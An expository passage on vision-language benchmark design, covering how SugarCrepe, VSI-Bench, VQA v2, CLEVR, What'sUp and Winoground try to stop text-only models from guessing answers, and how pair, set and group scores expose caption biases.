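Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe to replace tests that use implausible distractors, such as "the grass eating the horse." Each of its 7,512 items pairs a COCO photograph with a human-written caption and one distractor, so random guessing scores 50%. "Replace" distractors substitute a new object, attribute or relation for the original. "Swap" distractors exchange two objects or two attributes within the caption, and "Add" distractors insert an extra object or attribute. The researchers left out scrambled captions, which rarely read naturally,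 and negated ones, because the word "not" would identify the distractor.

In the first stage, ChatGPT wrote the distractors. Its prompts contained examples and instructions to write grammatical, sensible sentences that described a clearly different scene. For Replace and Add, ChatGPT first listed the objects, attributes or relations in the caption, then proposed a new one and wrote out the sentence. For Swap, it first checked whether the caption contained two things that could sensibly be swapped. Its distractors read much better than those of the older programs. For a caption about two bears play-fighting in the water, a program had replaced the water with soda, while ChatGPT replaced the bears with a flock of ducks. A person compared 100 Swap distractors of each kind and judged that ChatGPT's made more sense in 68 cases and the program's in 4.

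In the second stage, people compared the distractors with the photographs and removed those that were true. If ChatGPT changes "a man and a child" to "a man and a girl", the new caption may still be true.

The last stage, adversarial refinement, deletes items until two text scorers, Vera and a grammar model, do no better than chance. Each item has two score gaps:

g₁ = Vera(true caption) − Vera(distractor)

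g₂ = Grammar(true caption) − Grammar(distractor)

A positive gap means that the scorer rated the true caption higher. Both gaps lie between −1 and 1, so each item can be plotted as a point in a square. The researchers divided this square into 100 × 100 cells and paired each cell with the one opposite it across the centre, where both gaps have the reverse sign. They kept every item in the emptier cell of each pair and an equal number, chosen at random, from the fuller one.

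A grid of four cells is enough to show the effect. Suppose there are 84 items, distributed as follows before and after refinement:

| | Grammar model prefers true caption | Grammar model prefers distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Vera prefers true caption | 40 → 10 | 20 → 14 |
| Vera prefers distractor | 14 → 14 | 10 → 10 |

Before refinement, Vera picks the true caption in 60 of the 84 items (71%) and the grammar model in 54 (64%). After refinement, 48 items remain, and each model picks the true caption in 24 of them (50%).

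With only four cells, a program could still beat chance if the remaining positive gaps were mostly large and the negative ones small. It could pick the caption Vera scores higher when the gap is large and the other caption when it is small. The fine grid prevents this by keeping, for every item with a gap of about 0.3, another with a gap of about −0.3. No rule that uses only these two gaps can then do noticeably better than chance.

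On the finished set, Vera scored between 49.2% and 49.6% on the seven types of distractor, and the grammar model scored 50.0% on all of them. People scored between 97% and 100%.

### Re-testing models trained on hard negatives

The researchers used the new set to re-test NegCLIP, the method of training CLIP on hard negatives. For comparison, they also made distractors for COCO photographs with the older programs, again with two captions per item. They then fine-tuned the same CLIP model on COCO with different hard negatives, all made by program:

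| Hard negatives in training | Program's Replace | Program's Swap | SugarCrepe Replace | SugarCrepe Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 68.8 | 84.8 | 70.8 |
| Replace | 94.5 | 90.0 | 88.3 | 74.9 |
| Swap | 82.9 | 94.5 | 85.5 | 76.2 |
| Negation | 77.2 | 68.9 | 85.0 | 70.3 |

Training on swapped captions raised accuracy by 25.7 points on the program's swaps but by only 5.4 points on SugarCrepe's. The clearest case is training on negated captions, which raised accuracy on such captions from 61.2% to 99.5% but changed none of the three SugarCrepe scores (Replace, Swap and Add) by more than about half a point. Hsieh and colleagues concluded that the models had mostly learned to recognise the program's distractors. This agrees with the small gain that Wu and colleagues found on ARO's hard items.

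In a second re-test, *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) kept the distractors and added another true caption to each of 56,191 items by rewording the original without changing its meaning. For example, "cutting board next to pan" had the distractor "cutting board far from pan" and the rewording "cutting board near pan". A model had to score both true captions above the distractor. CLIP's accuracy fell by about 13% compared with the usual test, and the accuracy of models trained on hard negatives fell by up to 38.7%. Some decline is expected because the new rule lowers chance accuracy from one half to one third, but people still scored 99%.

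In one example, a fine-tuned model correctly scored "brown grass" above "blue grass" for a picture of brown grass, but scored "chestnut grass" below both. It had apparently learned to treat any change to a caption as an error. Training on rewordings as well as hard negatives reduced the problem and kept most of the gains on the older tests.

### Why SugarCrepe can still be solved blind

Other researchers soon relied on SugarCrepe as a test that a blind model could not pass. *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (2023) reports that models trained to write captions scored about 99% on its Add items, against 88.4% for the largest contrastive model in the comparison. The paper calls such results strong evidence that captioning teaches models something that contrastive training does not. The researchers also trained a captioner without images and tested it on ARO, but they don't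 report SugarCrepe results for it.

Udandarao and colleagues later ran that kind of test, and their blind captioners scored between 97.5% and 99.3% on the Add items. The 99% is therefore not evidence that the earlier models used the photographs. The next table shows two of the seven types and the average over all seven. Of the models in the table, only CLIP received the images.

| Model | Add object | Replace relation | Average of seven types |
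|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with image | 77.2 | 69.2 | 72.9 |
| Grammar model used as the filter | 46.2 | 53.1 | 52.7 |
| Same family, trained on MRPC | 88.5 | 63.6 | 67.8 |
| Same family, trained on QQP | 96.6 | 63.1 | 68.5 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 97.2 | 74.0 | 79.5 |
| Blind captioner | 97.5 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| Blind captioner, further trained on COCO captions | 98.1 | 81.7 | 82.3 |

Two models closely related to the grammar model, but trained on the sentence pairs in MRPC and QQP to recognise paraphrases, scored about 68% on a set where the grammar model itself scored near 50%. The best blind captioner, a version that had also been trained on images, averaged 82.4%.

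Lin and colleagues got a similar result with BLIP. With noise in place of the photographs, BLIP scored 75.9% on Replace, 77.1% on Swap and 70.9% on Add. CLIP scored only 63.3% on Swap even with the photographs. Using the photographs raised BLIP's scores by 14 to 20 points, to between 91.0% and 93.3%.

The refinement failed because it balanced only two scores per item. Within any cell of the grid, the true captions can still differ from the distractors in length, word choice or anything else that Vera and the grammar model don't measure. Hsieh and colleagues had acknowledged that their two scorers might not cover every clue.

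A third scorer would not have been enough, because the filter could not balance caption length without deleting nearly the whole Add category. The true caption is shorter in nearly all of the 2,754 Add items. Balancing length by the same method would require pairing these with items in which the true caption is longer, and there are almost none.

Another difference is that people wrote the true captions and ChatGPT wrote the distractors. Further training on COCO captions raised the text-only captioner's average from 78.8% to 82.3%, presumably because it learned how COCO's annotators write. Vo, Shoer and Penamakuri (2026), in *Whispers from the Neighbors*, provide more direct evidence. For each item, they picked whichever caption was closer to the human captions of a different, randomly chosen image. This identified the true caption 63.1% of the time, although the other image's captions did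 not describe the item's photograph.

Vo and colleagues nevertheless treat SugarCrepe as the only test in their comparison that can measure image use, because GPT-2 scored only 44.4% on it. One language model's low score is weak evidence for that, and it probably results from averaging the log-probabilities per word, which favours the longer captions in the Add items. The same averaging may explain why Lin and colleagues measured 40.9% on Add with Flan-T5-XL, which scored 97.2% on added objects in the audit by Udandarao and colleagues.

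The clues are also much stronger in some categories than in others. On replaced objects, CLIP scored 90.9% and the blind captioners scored between 58.2% and 71.6%, so CLIP clearly used the photographs. Without the two Add categories, CLIP averaged 73.1%, the text-only captioner 71.0% and the best captioner trained on COCO 76.0%. The Add items therefore account for most of the blind models' lead, but CLIP still had no clear advantage on average in the other five categories, even with the photographs.

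### Pruning the questions of VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues tried deletion on VSI-Bench, the set of template-based questions about videos of rooms. Their automatic method, Iterative Bias Pruning, uses the bias scores of the Test-set Stress-Test, which show how well a text-only model can answer each question. It adapts AFLite, a filter described in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), on which SugarCrepe's refinement also draws. The procedure is a loop:

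1. Compute the bias score of every question.
2. Delete a batch of the questions with the highest scores.
3. Train the text-only model again on the remaining questions and recompute their scores, because each deletion changes which answers are predictable.
4. Stop after deleting a set number of questions, or when no remaining score exceeds a chosen threshold.

For VSI-Bench, the text-only model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were hand-designed features, such as the average size of objects in a category.

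To make VSI-Bench-Debiased, a separate product, the researchers wrote a filter for each type of question. The filters used only statistics about the answers, such as how close an object's size is to the average for its category. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench measure 90.4 cm on average, with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a model hardly needs the video to estimate the size of one. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54.0%.

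Brown and colleagues measured the effect on LLaVA-Video-7B, which they had fine-tuned on questions from VSI-Bench's templates. The last column is the score with the video minus the score without it.

| Questions | Number | With video | Blind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 5,130 | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 2,362 | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| Iterative Bias Pruning within each question type | about 2,360 | – | – | 14.1 to 14.7 |
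| Random removal at the same rate | 2,362 | – | – | 12.4 |

Deleting the questions with the most predictable answers almost guarantees a lower blind score. The difference between the scores with and without the video is more informative, because it would not grow if the deletions simply made the test harder in both conditions. Random removal left this difference at 12.4 on average, so the increase to 16.7 depended on which questions the filters removed. The automatic method achieved about half of that increase. A version that ranked all multiple-choice questions together, and all numerical ones together, removed 19.5% of the questions and left the difference at 12.4.

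The benefit also depends on the model. The difference grew by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, a video model built for spatial questions, and by 4.3 points for the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video. These two had the highest blind scores of the seven models tested. For the other five, the change ranged from −0.5 to +2.2 points.

Pruning also changes what the test measures. The filters deleted 324 of the 378 medium-difficulty questions about relative direction, but only 5 of the 217 easy ones. A model's scores on the pruned and original sets are therefore not comparable, and Brown and colleagues released the pruned set as a separate test, VSI-Bench-Debiased. Some clues remain, since fine-tuning on the templates still raised the blind score on the pruned set from 20.3% to 32.0%. The researchers note that pruning can create new regularities, but they did not repeat the Stress-Test on the pruned set.

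As with SugarCrepe, the outcome depends on the scorer. The random forest chose 1,000 questions for deletion and a language model chose 200, but only 68 questions were on both lists. On MMMU, where blind models mostly use general knowledge, pruning had no clear effect. Deleting 100 of 900 questions raised the difference from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range that random deletions produced.

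Filtering can also distort comparisons between models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that models ranked differently on filtered language tests depending on which model did the filtering. A filtered test may be unfairly hard for models that share a pretrained base with the filter, which is a reason to publish which models were used. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a new test of visual perception, removes or rewrites questions that can be answered from the text alone, then drops those that current models answer too easily. The paper doesn't name the models used for the second step, so their effect on the ranking is unknown.

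A pruned set is still useful as a second test. *SpatialDuet* (2026) reports a gain of 6.9 points over an earlier model on part of VSI-Bench. It also re-scores the same predictions on 1,160 questions of VSI-Bench-Debiased and finds a similar gain, so the improvement is less likely to have come from the answer statistics.

Removing text clues does not remove other shortcuts. *ASTERISM* (2026) describes an audit of 32,688 items from 19 tests, most of which were meant to require several images. The question alone was enough to answer 3.0% of the items, and a single image was enough for another 21.2%, which a text-only filter would have missed.

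### Recommendations of the 2025 audit

Udandarao and colleagues advise against relying on a single model to filter captions. They recommend that the true captions and the distractors come from the same source, either people or one generator. This would remove differences in style, such as those between COCO's annotators and ChatGPT, but not the textual prior, since "a mug on a table" remains the better guess whoever writes the captions.

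They also recommend using several true captions and several distractors per image. More distractors lower the chance score, but they don't necessarily stop a program that chooses captions by their wording. ARO's word-order items have five captions each, yet the best blind programs solved nearly all of them. Additional true captions are more useful against models that reject any rewording. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) still reports SugarCrepe scores but calls the test insufficient for this reason. It adds SugarCrepe++, in which two differently worded true captions must both score higher than the distractor.

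Their remaining recommendation is to include several images and several captions in each item and test matching in both directions. A model must find the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption, and gets credit only if all the matches are correct. This requires an image for every caption, including the distractors. *BiVLC* (2024) adds such images to SugarCrepe, producing almost 3,000 items with two images and two captions each. Each caption is now correct for only one of the two images, so a preference for one caption helps on one image and hurts on the other.

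Of these recommendations, only matching in both directions requires new images, and only it makes the default relation wrong as often as it is right. The new images must not introduce clues of their own. Udandarao and colleagues found that a model can easily tell program-generated distractor images from real photographs. Photographing both scenes with the same camera avoids that problem, but someone has to arrange each scene by hand, for example by putting the mug under the table.

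## Photographing the same objects in every relation

Years before What'sUp, researchers were pairing the same text with several pictures, each with a different correct answer. They started with VQA, the set of questions about photographs in which "tennis" and "2" were safe guesses.

### Two pictures for one question

A program that always answered "yes" got 68% of the yes/no questions in VQA right, and a network that received only the question got more than 78%. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, tried to fix this for the part of VQA that uses clipart scenes, which are easy to edit. They paid workers to change a scene as little as possible so that the answer to a yes/no question flipped. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. This balanced the answers to each question individually. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question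 Answering* (2016) reports that guessing without seeing the scene succeeds on slightly more than half of the balanced set, with the excess due to disagreement between annotators.

Some items had no partner with the opposite answer. The clipart library had no rain, so workers could not change a scene to make the answer to "Is it raining?" "yes". In other cases a worker changed the scene, but the most common answer among ten people was not the intended one. About 80% of the items in the balanced test set had a partner with the opposite answer, compared with 7% in the original.

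Goyal and colleagues extended the idea to photographs and all kinds of questions in VQA v2. They couldn't edit photographs this way, so they searched for existing ones. For each photograph, a program found the 24 most similar ones in COCO, using features from an image-recognition network. A worker then picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. For example, if the question is what the woman is doing, the new photograph must also show a woman. Ten more people answered the question for the chosen photograph. VQA v2 has about 1.1 million combinations of image and question, nearly twice as many as the original.

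A network that received only the questions, trained on the original VQA, scored 48.2% on that dataset and 41.4% on the balanced version. Training it on balanced data raised the second score only to 43.0%. Balancing reduced the textual prior, but much of it remained. If every yes/no question were paired with one image for each answer, a program that couldn't see the images would answer about half correctly. On the yes/no questions in VQA v2's test set, the question-only network scored 67.0%, and always answering "yes" scored 61.2%.

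Missing pairs probably explain much of this. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, and for about 9% the ten people gave the same majority answer as before. Workers often gave up when the alternative was rare, as with "What color is the banana?", which required a banana that wasn't yellow, so searching for photographs tends to fail where the prior is strongest. Kamath and colleagues had the same trouble when they searched Google Images for a mug under a table.

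### Rendered scenes in CLEVR

One way to avoid the problem is to render the images with 3D software. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) contains 100,000 such images and about a million questions generated for them. Each scene has three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colors. A program placed the objects at random, so a cube has no usual position relative to a sphere for a model to rely on.

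CLEVR has four spatial relations: left, right, in front and behind. The everyday meaning of these words varies with context, which the researchers found difficult to match, so they used a geometric rule. They projected the camera's viewing direction onto the ground and counted an object as behind another if it lay further along that direction. The program also kept the objects' centers slightly apart in the picture, both horizontally and vertically, which made ambiguous cases of left and right less common.

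Some questions have skewed answers even when the scenes are random. Johnson and colleagues therefore grouped the questions into 90 families, each built on one template, such as "How many [color] [material] things are there?", and discarded questions within each family until the answers were about equally common. A network that received only the questions then scored close to chance when asked about a property of an object, with about 12.5% for the eight colors and 33.3% for the three shapes.

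CLEVR gives up realism for control. Johnson and colleagues warn that a hand-written program with built-in knowledge of CLEVR's few shapes might do well on it and be useless on real photographs, and they recommend using CLEVR together with other tests. What'sUp partly addresses this limitation. Kamath and colleagues called their photographs RealCLEVR in an earlier abstract.

### Making the What'sUp photographs

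What'sUp consists of 820 photographs in 205 sets of four. Kamath and colleagues took them with a camera on a tripod, kept the lighting nearly constant and changed only the placement of the objects between shots. They kept the background as bare as possible to make clear which objects each caption referred to. The four photographs in a set share the same four captions, which differ only in the preposition.

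In Subset A, an object is on, under, to the left of or to the right of a table, chair or armchair. The objects are household items, with at least one exception, a dog that the researchers coaxed onto a table with treats because people mostly photograph dogs under tables. In Subset B, two objects stand on a black tabletop, one in front of, behind, to the left of or to the right of the other. They are closer in size than the pairs in Subset A, and neither has an obvious place relative to the other. Left and right are from the viewer's perspective, as in CLEVR.

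Subset A has 412 photographs (103 sets of four) and Subset B has 408 (102 sets), but the original paper's text swaps the two totals. Cui and colleagues, who used the released files, counted 412 in Subset A, half showing left or right and half showing on or under. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives 408 for Subset B, with 102 per relation. The original paper's scores also fit these totals. One CLIP model scores 30.3% on Subset A, which is 125 out of 412, and no whole number out of 408 rounds to 30.3%. NegCLIP's 36.3% on Subset B is 148 out of 408 and is impossible with 412.

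### Why a blind program scores exactly 25%

The main advantage of this design is that nobody needs to test whether the answers can be inferred from the captions alone, because a short proof shows that they can't.

Each set has four photographs, i₁, i₂, i₃ and i₄, and four captions, t₁, t₂, t₃ and t₄, where t₁ is true of i₁, t₂ of i₂ and so on. A model that receives the image gives each caption a score s(t, i), which can change from one photograph to the next. A program that receives only the captions gives each a score s(t) that is the same for all four photographs, so the caption with the highest score, which it chooses, is also the same. If it chooses t₂, for example, it is right for i₂ and wrong for the other three. Whichever caption it chooses, it gets one photograph in four right, or 205 out of 820 (25%).

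Guessing at random doesn't help either. If the program chooses the four captions with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, its expected number of right answers in a set is

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ = 1

because the probabilities of its four possible choices have to add up to one. This is again 25%, although a randomizing program may score a little more or less on a particular run.

A language model given only the captions scores 25% on What'sUp however much it has learned about mugs and tables, the same as a program that always picks the caption that comes first alphabetically. By contrast, SugarCrepe's filter balanced the captions against two text scorers, and other text scorers could still pick out many of the true ones.

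The proof depends on two conditions. First, the program must not receive anything else that varies with the photograph. If a test always listed the true caption first, a program could score 100% by picking the first one, so the test must either randomize the order or have the model score each caption separately.

The second condition is that the model stays the same for all four photographs. A model that has learned the answers to three of them can find the fourth by elimination. The Test-set Stress-Test could allow this, because its random folds could put three photographs of a set in the training data and the fourth in the test data. Keeping each set in one fold prevents this, and the model then scores 25% again, however long it trains.

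### Three kinds of balance

Test makers can balance relations over the whole test, balance them for each object pair, or choose object pairs that have no default relation. These measures protect against different textual priors.

Balance over the whole test is the weakest kind of balance. Suppose a test has 100 photographs of a mug and a table and 100 of a dog and a table. The mug is on the table in 80 photographs and under it in 20, while the dog is on the table in 20 and under it in 80. "On" and "under" are each right 100 times, so a program that always answers "on" scores 50%. But a program that answers "on" for mugs and "under" for dogs scores 80%. If the mug were always on the table and the dog always under it, that program would score 100%, as in the earlier example of mugs and shoes.

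In general, the highest score that the object names allow is

best blind score = Σ w(o) × max P(r | o)

The sum runs over all object pairs o, where w(o) is the share of the test's photographs that show the pair, P(r | o) is the share of those photographs in which relation r is true, and the maximum is over the relations. Making each relation equally common across the whole test does not usefully limit this sum. With four relations, each maximum, and therefore the sum, falls to 1/4 only when every relation is equally common for every object pair, as in What'sUp.

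Balance within each object pair stops a textual prior from raising a model's score, but the prior can still lower it. If, as before, the words alone favor "on" by nine to one, a model whose vision favors the true relation by only five to one will answer "on" for every photograph of the mug and the table. If "on" and "under" are the only captions, it scores 50%, the same as a blind program, even though its vision favors the right relation in every photograph.

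The same model would score 100% on two objects that have no default relation. A low score on Subset A may therefore mean either that the model doesn't detect the relation, or that it does but the textual prior outweighs the visual evidence.

Choosing object pairs without a default relation removes that ambiguity but doesn't guarantee a low blind score. A fork may have no natural place relative to a candle, but if the fork is on the left in 70 of 100 photographs, a model trained on similar questions can learn to answer "left". Subset B avoids this because it is also balanced within each object pair.

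| Design, with four relations | Highest possible blind score | Effect of a default relation on a model with weak vision |
|---|---|---|
| Relations balanced over the whole test | Up to 100% | Raises the score if most photographs follow the default |
| Relations balanced for each object pair (Subset A) | 25% | Makes the model miss unusual photographs |
| No default relation, relations unbalanced | Up to 100%, after training on similar questions | None |
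| No default relation, relations balanced for each object pair (Subset B) | 25% | None |

Subset B is marked "None" because the researchers judged that its object pairs have no obvious default. They don't report testing which of the four captions a language model rates as most likely. A model can also favor one relation word regardless of the objects. Ma and colleagues rendered scenes of a sphere with a cube or a dog, and found cases in which a model chose correctly between "left" and "right" but switched to "behind" when that was added as a third option, with the options in any order. Such a preference alone can't raise a model's score above 25%, but it can lower the score on Subset B, just as a default relation does on Subset A.

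The difference between a model's scores on Subset A and Subset B does not isolate the effect of the default relation, because the subsets differ in other ways too. Only A has "on" and "under", only B has "in front of" and "behind", and the object sizes and backgrounds also differ. Comparing on/under with left/right within Subset A is also confounded. Cui and colleagues point out that it compares relations of support, where one object holds up another, with relations that depend on the direction of view.

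### COCO-spatial and GQA-spatial

The same paper introduced two larger sets, built from existing photographs. For COCO-spatial, the researchers used the object labels in COCO's validation photographs. They kept 2,687 images in which each object named in the caption appeared only once and filled at least 3% of the picture.

GQA-spatial comes from GQA, a collection of questions about photographs in Visual Genome. More than 92% of GQA's validation questions require several kinds of reasoning at once. For example, to tell whether there are men to the left of the person holding the umbrella, a model has to find that person before it can judge the relation. The researchers selected questions that were only about an object's position in the picture or relative to another object. They removed confusing images by hand, leaving 1,451, and turned the questions into captions.

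Both sets of found photographs have only two captions per image, because such photographs usually show more than one relation at once. If a cat is above a suitcase and also to the left of it, "above" and "left" are both true. The researchers therefore made the two captions opposites, such as left and right or above and below. For What'sUp, they arranged the objects so that only one of four captions fitted each image.

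| Set | Images | Captions per image | Same objects in every relation | Score without the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp, Subset A | 412 | 4 | Yes | 25%, by proof |
| What'sUp, Subset B | 408 | 4 | Yes | 25%, by proof |
| COCO-spatial | 2,687 | 2 | No | 50%, assumed |
| GQA-spatial | 1,451 | 2 | No | 50%, assumed |

The paper's main results have a row labelled "Random / Text-only", with 25% for What'sUp and 50% for COCO-spatial and GQA-spatial. The label is correct for What'sUp, where a text-only model has to score the same as random guessing. For the other two sets, 50% is only the score for random guessing. The paper describes no experiment with a text-only model on either set, and the same row is labelled "Random chance" in its more detailed results.

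The true text-only score is probably higher than 50%, at least for "above" and "below". COCO-spatial doesn't pair each photograph with another in which the same objects have swapped places, so its captions follow the objects' usual arrangement. Text-only programs did well on relations from the same two sources, COCO and Visual Genome, and Kamath and colleagues cite GPT-1's high score on VALSE's spatial items as a reason for making What'sUp. A text-only score near 50% is more plausible for "left" and "right", since few objects have a usual side.

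One of the paper's results is hard to interpret without a text-only baseline. Fine-tuning a CLIP model on training data of the same kind as COCO-spatial and GQA-spatial raised its COCO-spatial score from 47.4% to 63.9%, but its What'sUp score fell from 31.0% to 26.7%. The researchers suggest that What'sUp's images are too different from the training data, or that its arrangements are too unusual. The model may also have learned which relations go with which objects, which would help on COCO-spatial but not on What'sUp. Training a text-only model on the same captions would have shown how much of the gain was possible without the images.

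### Photographs, renders and generated images

Staging photographs is slow, and each pair of objects yields only four images. The researchers list the small size of their datasets, especially What'sUp, as a limitation. There are even fewer independent cases than images, because the four photographs in a set share the same objects, and all of Subset A uses tables, chairs and armchairs. Cui and colleagues calculated their margins of error as if the questions were independent, and say the margins are therefore somewhat too narrow.

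Rendering images takes less work than photographing objects. Ma and colleagues made three sets of 2,000 images, each with exactly 500 per relation, and anyone with their software could make more. A program that places the objects also records their exact positions, so nobody has to label the images. But scores on rendered images may not carry over to photographs. Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025), in *CIVET*, generated test images that balance the positions and the correct answers, and they caution that their simple objects may make models look better than they are.

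*CompoSET* used an image generator, rather than a camera, to make 1,776 realistic edited versions of 80 scenes, each differing from the original in one respect, such as a color, a count or a position. The scenes contain many more objects than What'sUp's, about 21 on average according to an automatic detector. But generators make mistakes, so people have to check the images. One of the researchers checked all 2,287 attempts and rejected 511 (22.4%), for example because an unrelated object had moved. A later check of 300 accepted pairs found unintended changes in two (0.67%). Only 199 of the edits concern spatial relations, and each gives an object pair one alternative arrangement instead of What'sUp's three.

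*CompoSET* also measured how much changes between the images that a test compares:

| Images compared | Pixels that differ, on average |
|---|---|
| *CompoSET*, generated edits of one scene | 8.3% |
| What'sUp, staged photographs | 11.1% |
| Five sets with a different scene for each caption, including *BiVLC* | about 97% |

By this measure, careful photography with a tripod controls a scene almost as tightly as an image generator does. The figure for generated images also varies with the edit. When the edit concerned a pose, an action or who does what to whom, 21% to 31% of the pixels changed, because the generator often redrew more than it had to. Using a different scene for each caption, as *BiVLC* does, can also make a preference for one caption useless. But if nearly every pixel differs, a model may match images and captions by the setting or the style instead of the relation.

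The fixed camera position has made the photographs easy to reuse. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes 1,074 new images, each merged from two What'sUp photographs so that, for example, one object is to the left of a chair and another is to its right. This merging worked only for left and right.

What'sUp uses real photographs, but its scenes are unusually tidy, which makes a model's failures easier to interpret. People got all 100 sampled items right, and when a model confuses left and right on an empty black tabletop, the cause can't be clutter or a half-hidden object. A high score is less informative about ordinary photographs, in which the mug may be one of twenty things on a kitchen counter. COCO-spatial is closer to ordinary photographs, but anyone who uses it for that reason should measure the text-only score first.

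## Scoring pairs and sets of images together

A blind program and random guessing both score 25% on What'sUp. A model that scores about 25% could therefore be giving the same answer every time or answering at random, and scoring each photograph separately doesn't show which. Kamath and colleagues also report two stricter scores that distinguish these cases. Both require photographs of the same objects in every relation.

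### Individual, pair and set accuracy

Individual accuracy is the share of photographs for which the right caption scores highest. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model gets both photographs right. The two photographs in a pair show opposite relations, such as the mug on the table and the mug under it. Set accuracy is the share of object pairs for which the model gets all four photographs right. The 412 photographs of Subset A form 206 pairs and 103 sets.

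Someone who guesses independently for each photograph has a 1/4 chance of getting one photograph right, a (1/4)² = 1/16 chance of getting both photographs of a pair right, and a (1/4)⁴ = 1/256 chance of getting all four photographs of a set right. A caption-only scorer, which rates the captions without the image, gets only one photograph in each set right, so its pair and set accuracy are zero.

| Percent correct | Individual | Pair | Set |
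|---|---|---|---|
| Independent guessing | 25.0 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Caption-only scorer | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) on Subset A | 30.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The last row shows the most widely tested version of CLIP. Its individual accuracy is slightly better than chance, with 125 photographs right compared with about 103 expected from guessing. But it got both photographs right in only one pair, while guessing would do so in about 13. It got one photograph right in 123 pairs and neither right in the remaining 82. A model whose answer hardly changes between the two photographs of a pair would produce this pattern. When Kamath and colleagues inspected the models' errors, they found that some models always chose the same one or two prepositions, while others seemed to answer at random.

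A model can use the photographs and still have a pair accuracy near zero. Suppose it answers "on" whenever the mug is on or under the table, and "left" whenever the mug is to the left or right of it. The model distinguishes vertical from horizontal arrangements, and its individual accuracy is 50%, but its pair accuracy is zero because it never distinguishes a relation from its opposite.

Even good models score lower on pairs and sets than on single photographs. If a model is right about 90% of photographs and its errors are independent, it gets 81% of pairs and 66% of sets right, so a set accuracy of 66% does not indicate a special weakness.

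### Winoground's text, image and group scores

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) scored matched images together before What'sUp did. It has 400 items, each with two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". Four experts wrote the captions and chose the images from a stock photo library. The format comes from Winograd schemas, pairs of nearly identical sentences that test common sense. Earlier research on these schemas had found that scoring the two sentences separately makes models look better than they are.

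Let i₁ and i₂ be the images, t₁ and t₂ their captions, and s(t, i) the model's matching score. An item counts towards the text score if each image gets its own caption:

s(t₁, i₁) > s(t₂, i₁) and s(t₂, i₂) > s(t₁, i₂)

It counts towards the image score if each caption gets its own image:

s(t₁, i₁) > s(t₁, i₂) and s(t₂, i₂) > s(t₂, i₁)

It counts towards the group score only if all four comparisons are right.

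If the four matching scores are random numbers, each comparison is right half the time. The two comparisons in the text score involve different numbers, so both are right in 1/4 of cases, and the same is true of the image score. The group score requires both correct combinations of image and caption to score higher than both wrong ones. Four numbers can come in 24 orders, and the correct combinations rank in the top two in 4 of these, so chance is 4/24, or 16.7%.

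A caption-only scorer gets a text score of zero because it ranks the same caption higher for both images, which is wrong for one of them. Its image score is also zero because it gives both images the same score, and ties don't count as correct. The text score works like pair accuracy on What'sUp, and its chance level is 25% instead of 6.3% only because there are two captions to choose from instead of four.

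| Percent of items | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| VinVL, highest group score in 2022 | 37.8 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |

All the models that Thrush and colleagues tested had group scores below chance. As with CLIP's pair accuracy, a score below chance suggests a fixed preference. Most models had a group score of zero on items that use two photographs from the same series, usually with the same people and background. The researchers infer that the models always chose the same image whatever the caption, or the same caption whatever the image, perhaps because they couldn't tell such similar photographs apart. What'sUp's photographs are also very similar to one another, so models could show the same fixed preference there.

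### Visual evidence and the caption offset

A model can have a pair accuracy of zero even if it detects every relation. To see how, write the matching score as the sum of two parts:

s(t, i) = v(t, i) + b(t)

Here v(t, i) is the visual evidence, which depends on how well the caption fits the image, and b(t) is the caption offset, which is the same for every image. Suppose the offset is 2 for "on" and 0 for the other three captions. The visual evidence is 1 for the true caption and 0 for the others, so the model's vision is perfect. These are its scores for one set:

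| Photograph | "on" | "under" | "left" | "right" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on table | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | on |
| Mug under table | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | on |
| Mug left of table | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | on |
| Mug right of table | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | on |

The model answers "on" every time, so its individual accuracy is 25% and its pair and set accuracy are zero, the same as for a program that has no access to the photographs.

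Now turn the task around and ask which photograph best fits each caption. This means comparing the scores within a column instead of a row. "On" scores 3 with the right photograph and 2 with the others, and each of the other captions scores 1 with the right photograph and 0 elsewhere. The model gets all four right. The offset has no effect because it cancels when the caption stays the same:

s(t, i) − s(t, i′) = v(t, i) − v(t, i′)

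The same offset can raise a score on ordinary photographs and lower it on balanced ones. The next table compares four models on 100 ordinary photographs, 90 of them with the mug on the table, and on a balanced set like What'sUp. "No vision" means the visual evidence is always 0, and the model breaks ties at random.

| Model | Ordinary photographs | Balanced set, choosing captions | Balanced set, choosing images |
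|---|---|---|---|
| No vision, no offset | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| No vision, offset of 2 for "on" | 90% | 25% | 25% |
| Perfect vision, offset of 2 for "on" | 90% | 25% | 100% |
| Perfect vision, no offset | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two middle rows differ only in the last column, so testing only the choice of caption can't distinguish a blind model from one that detects every relation.

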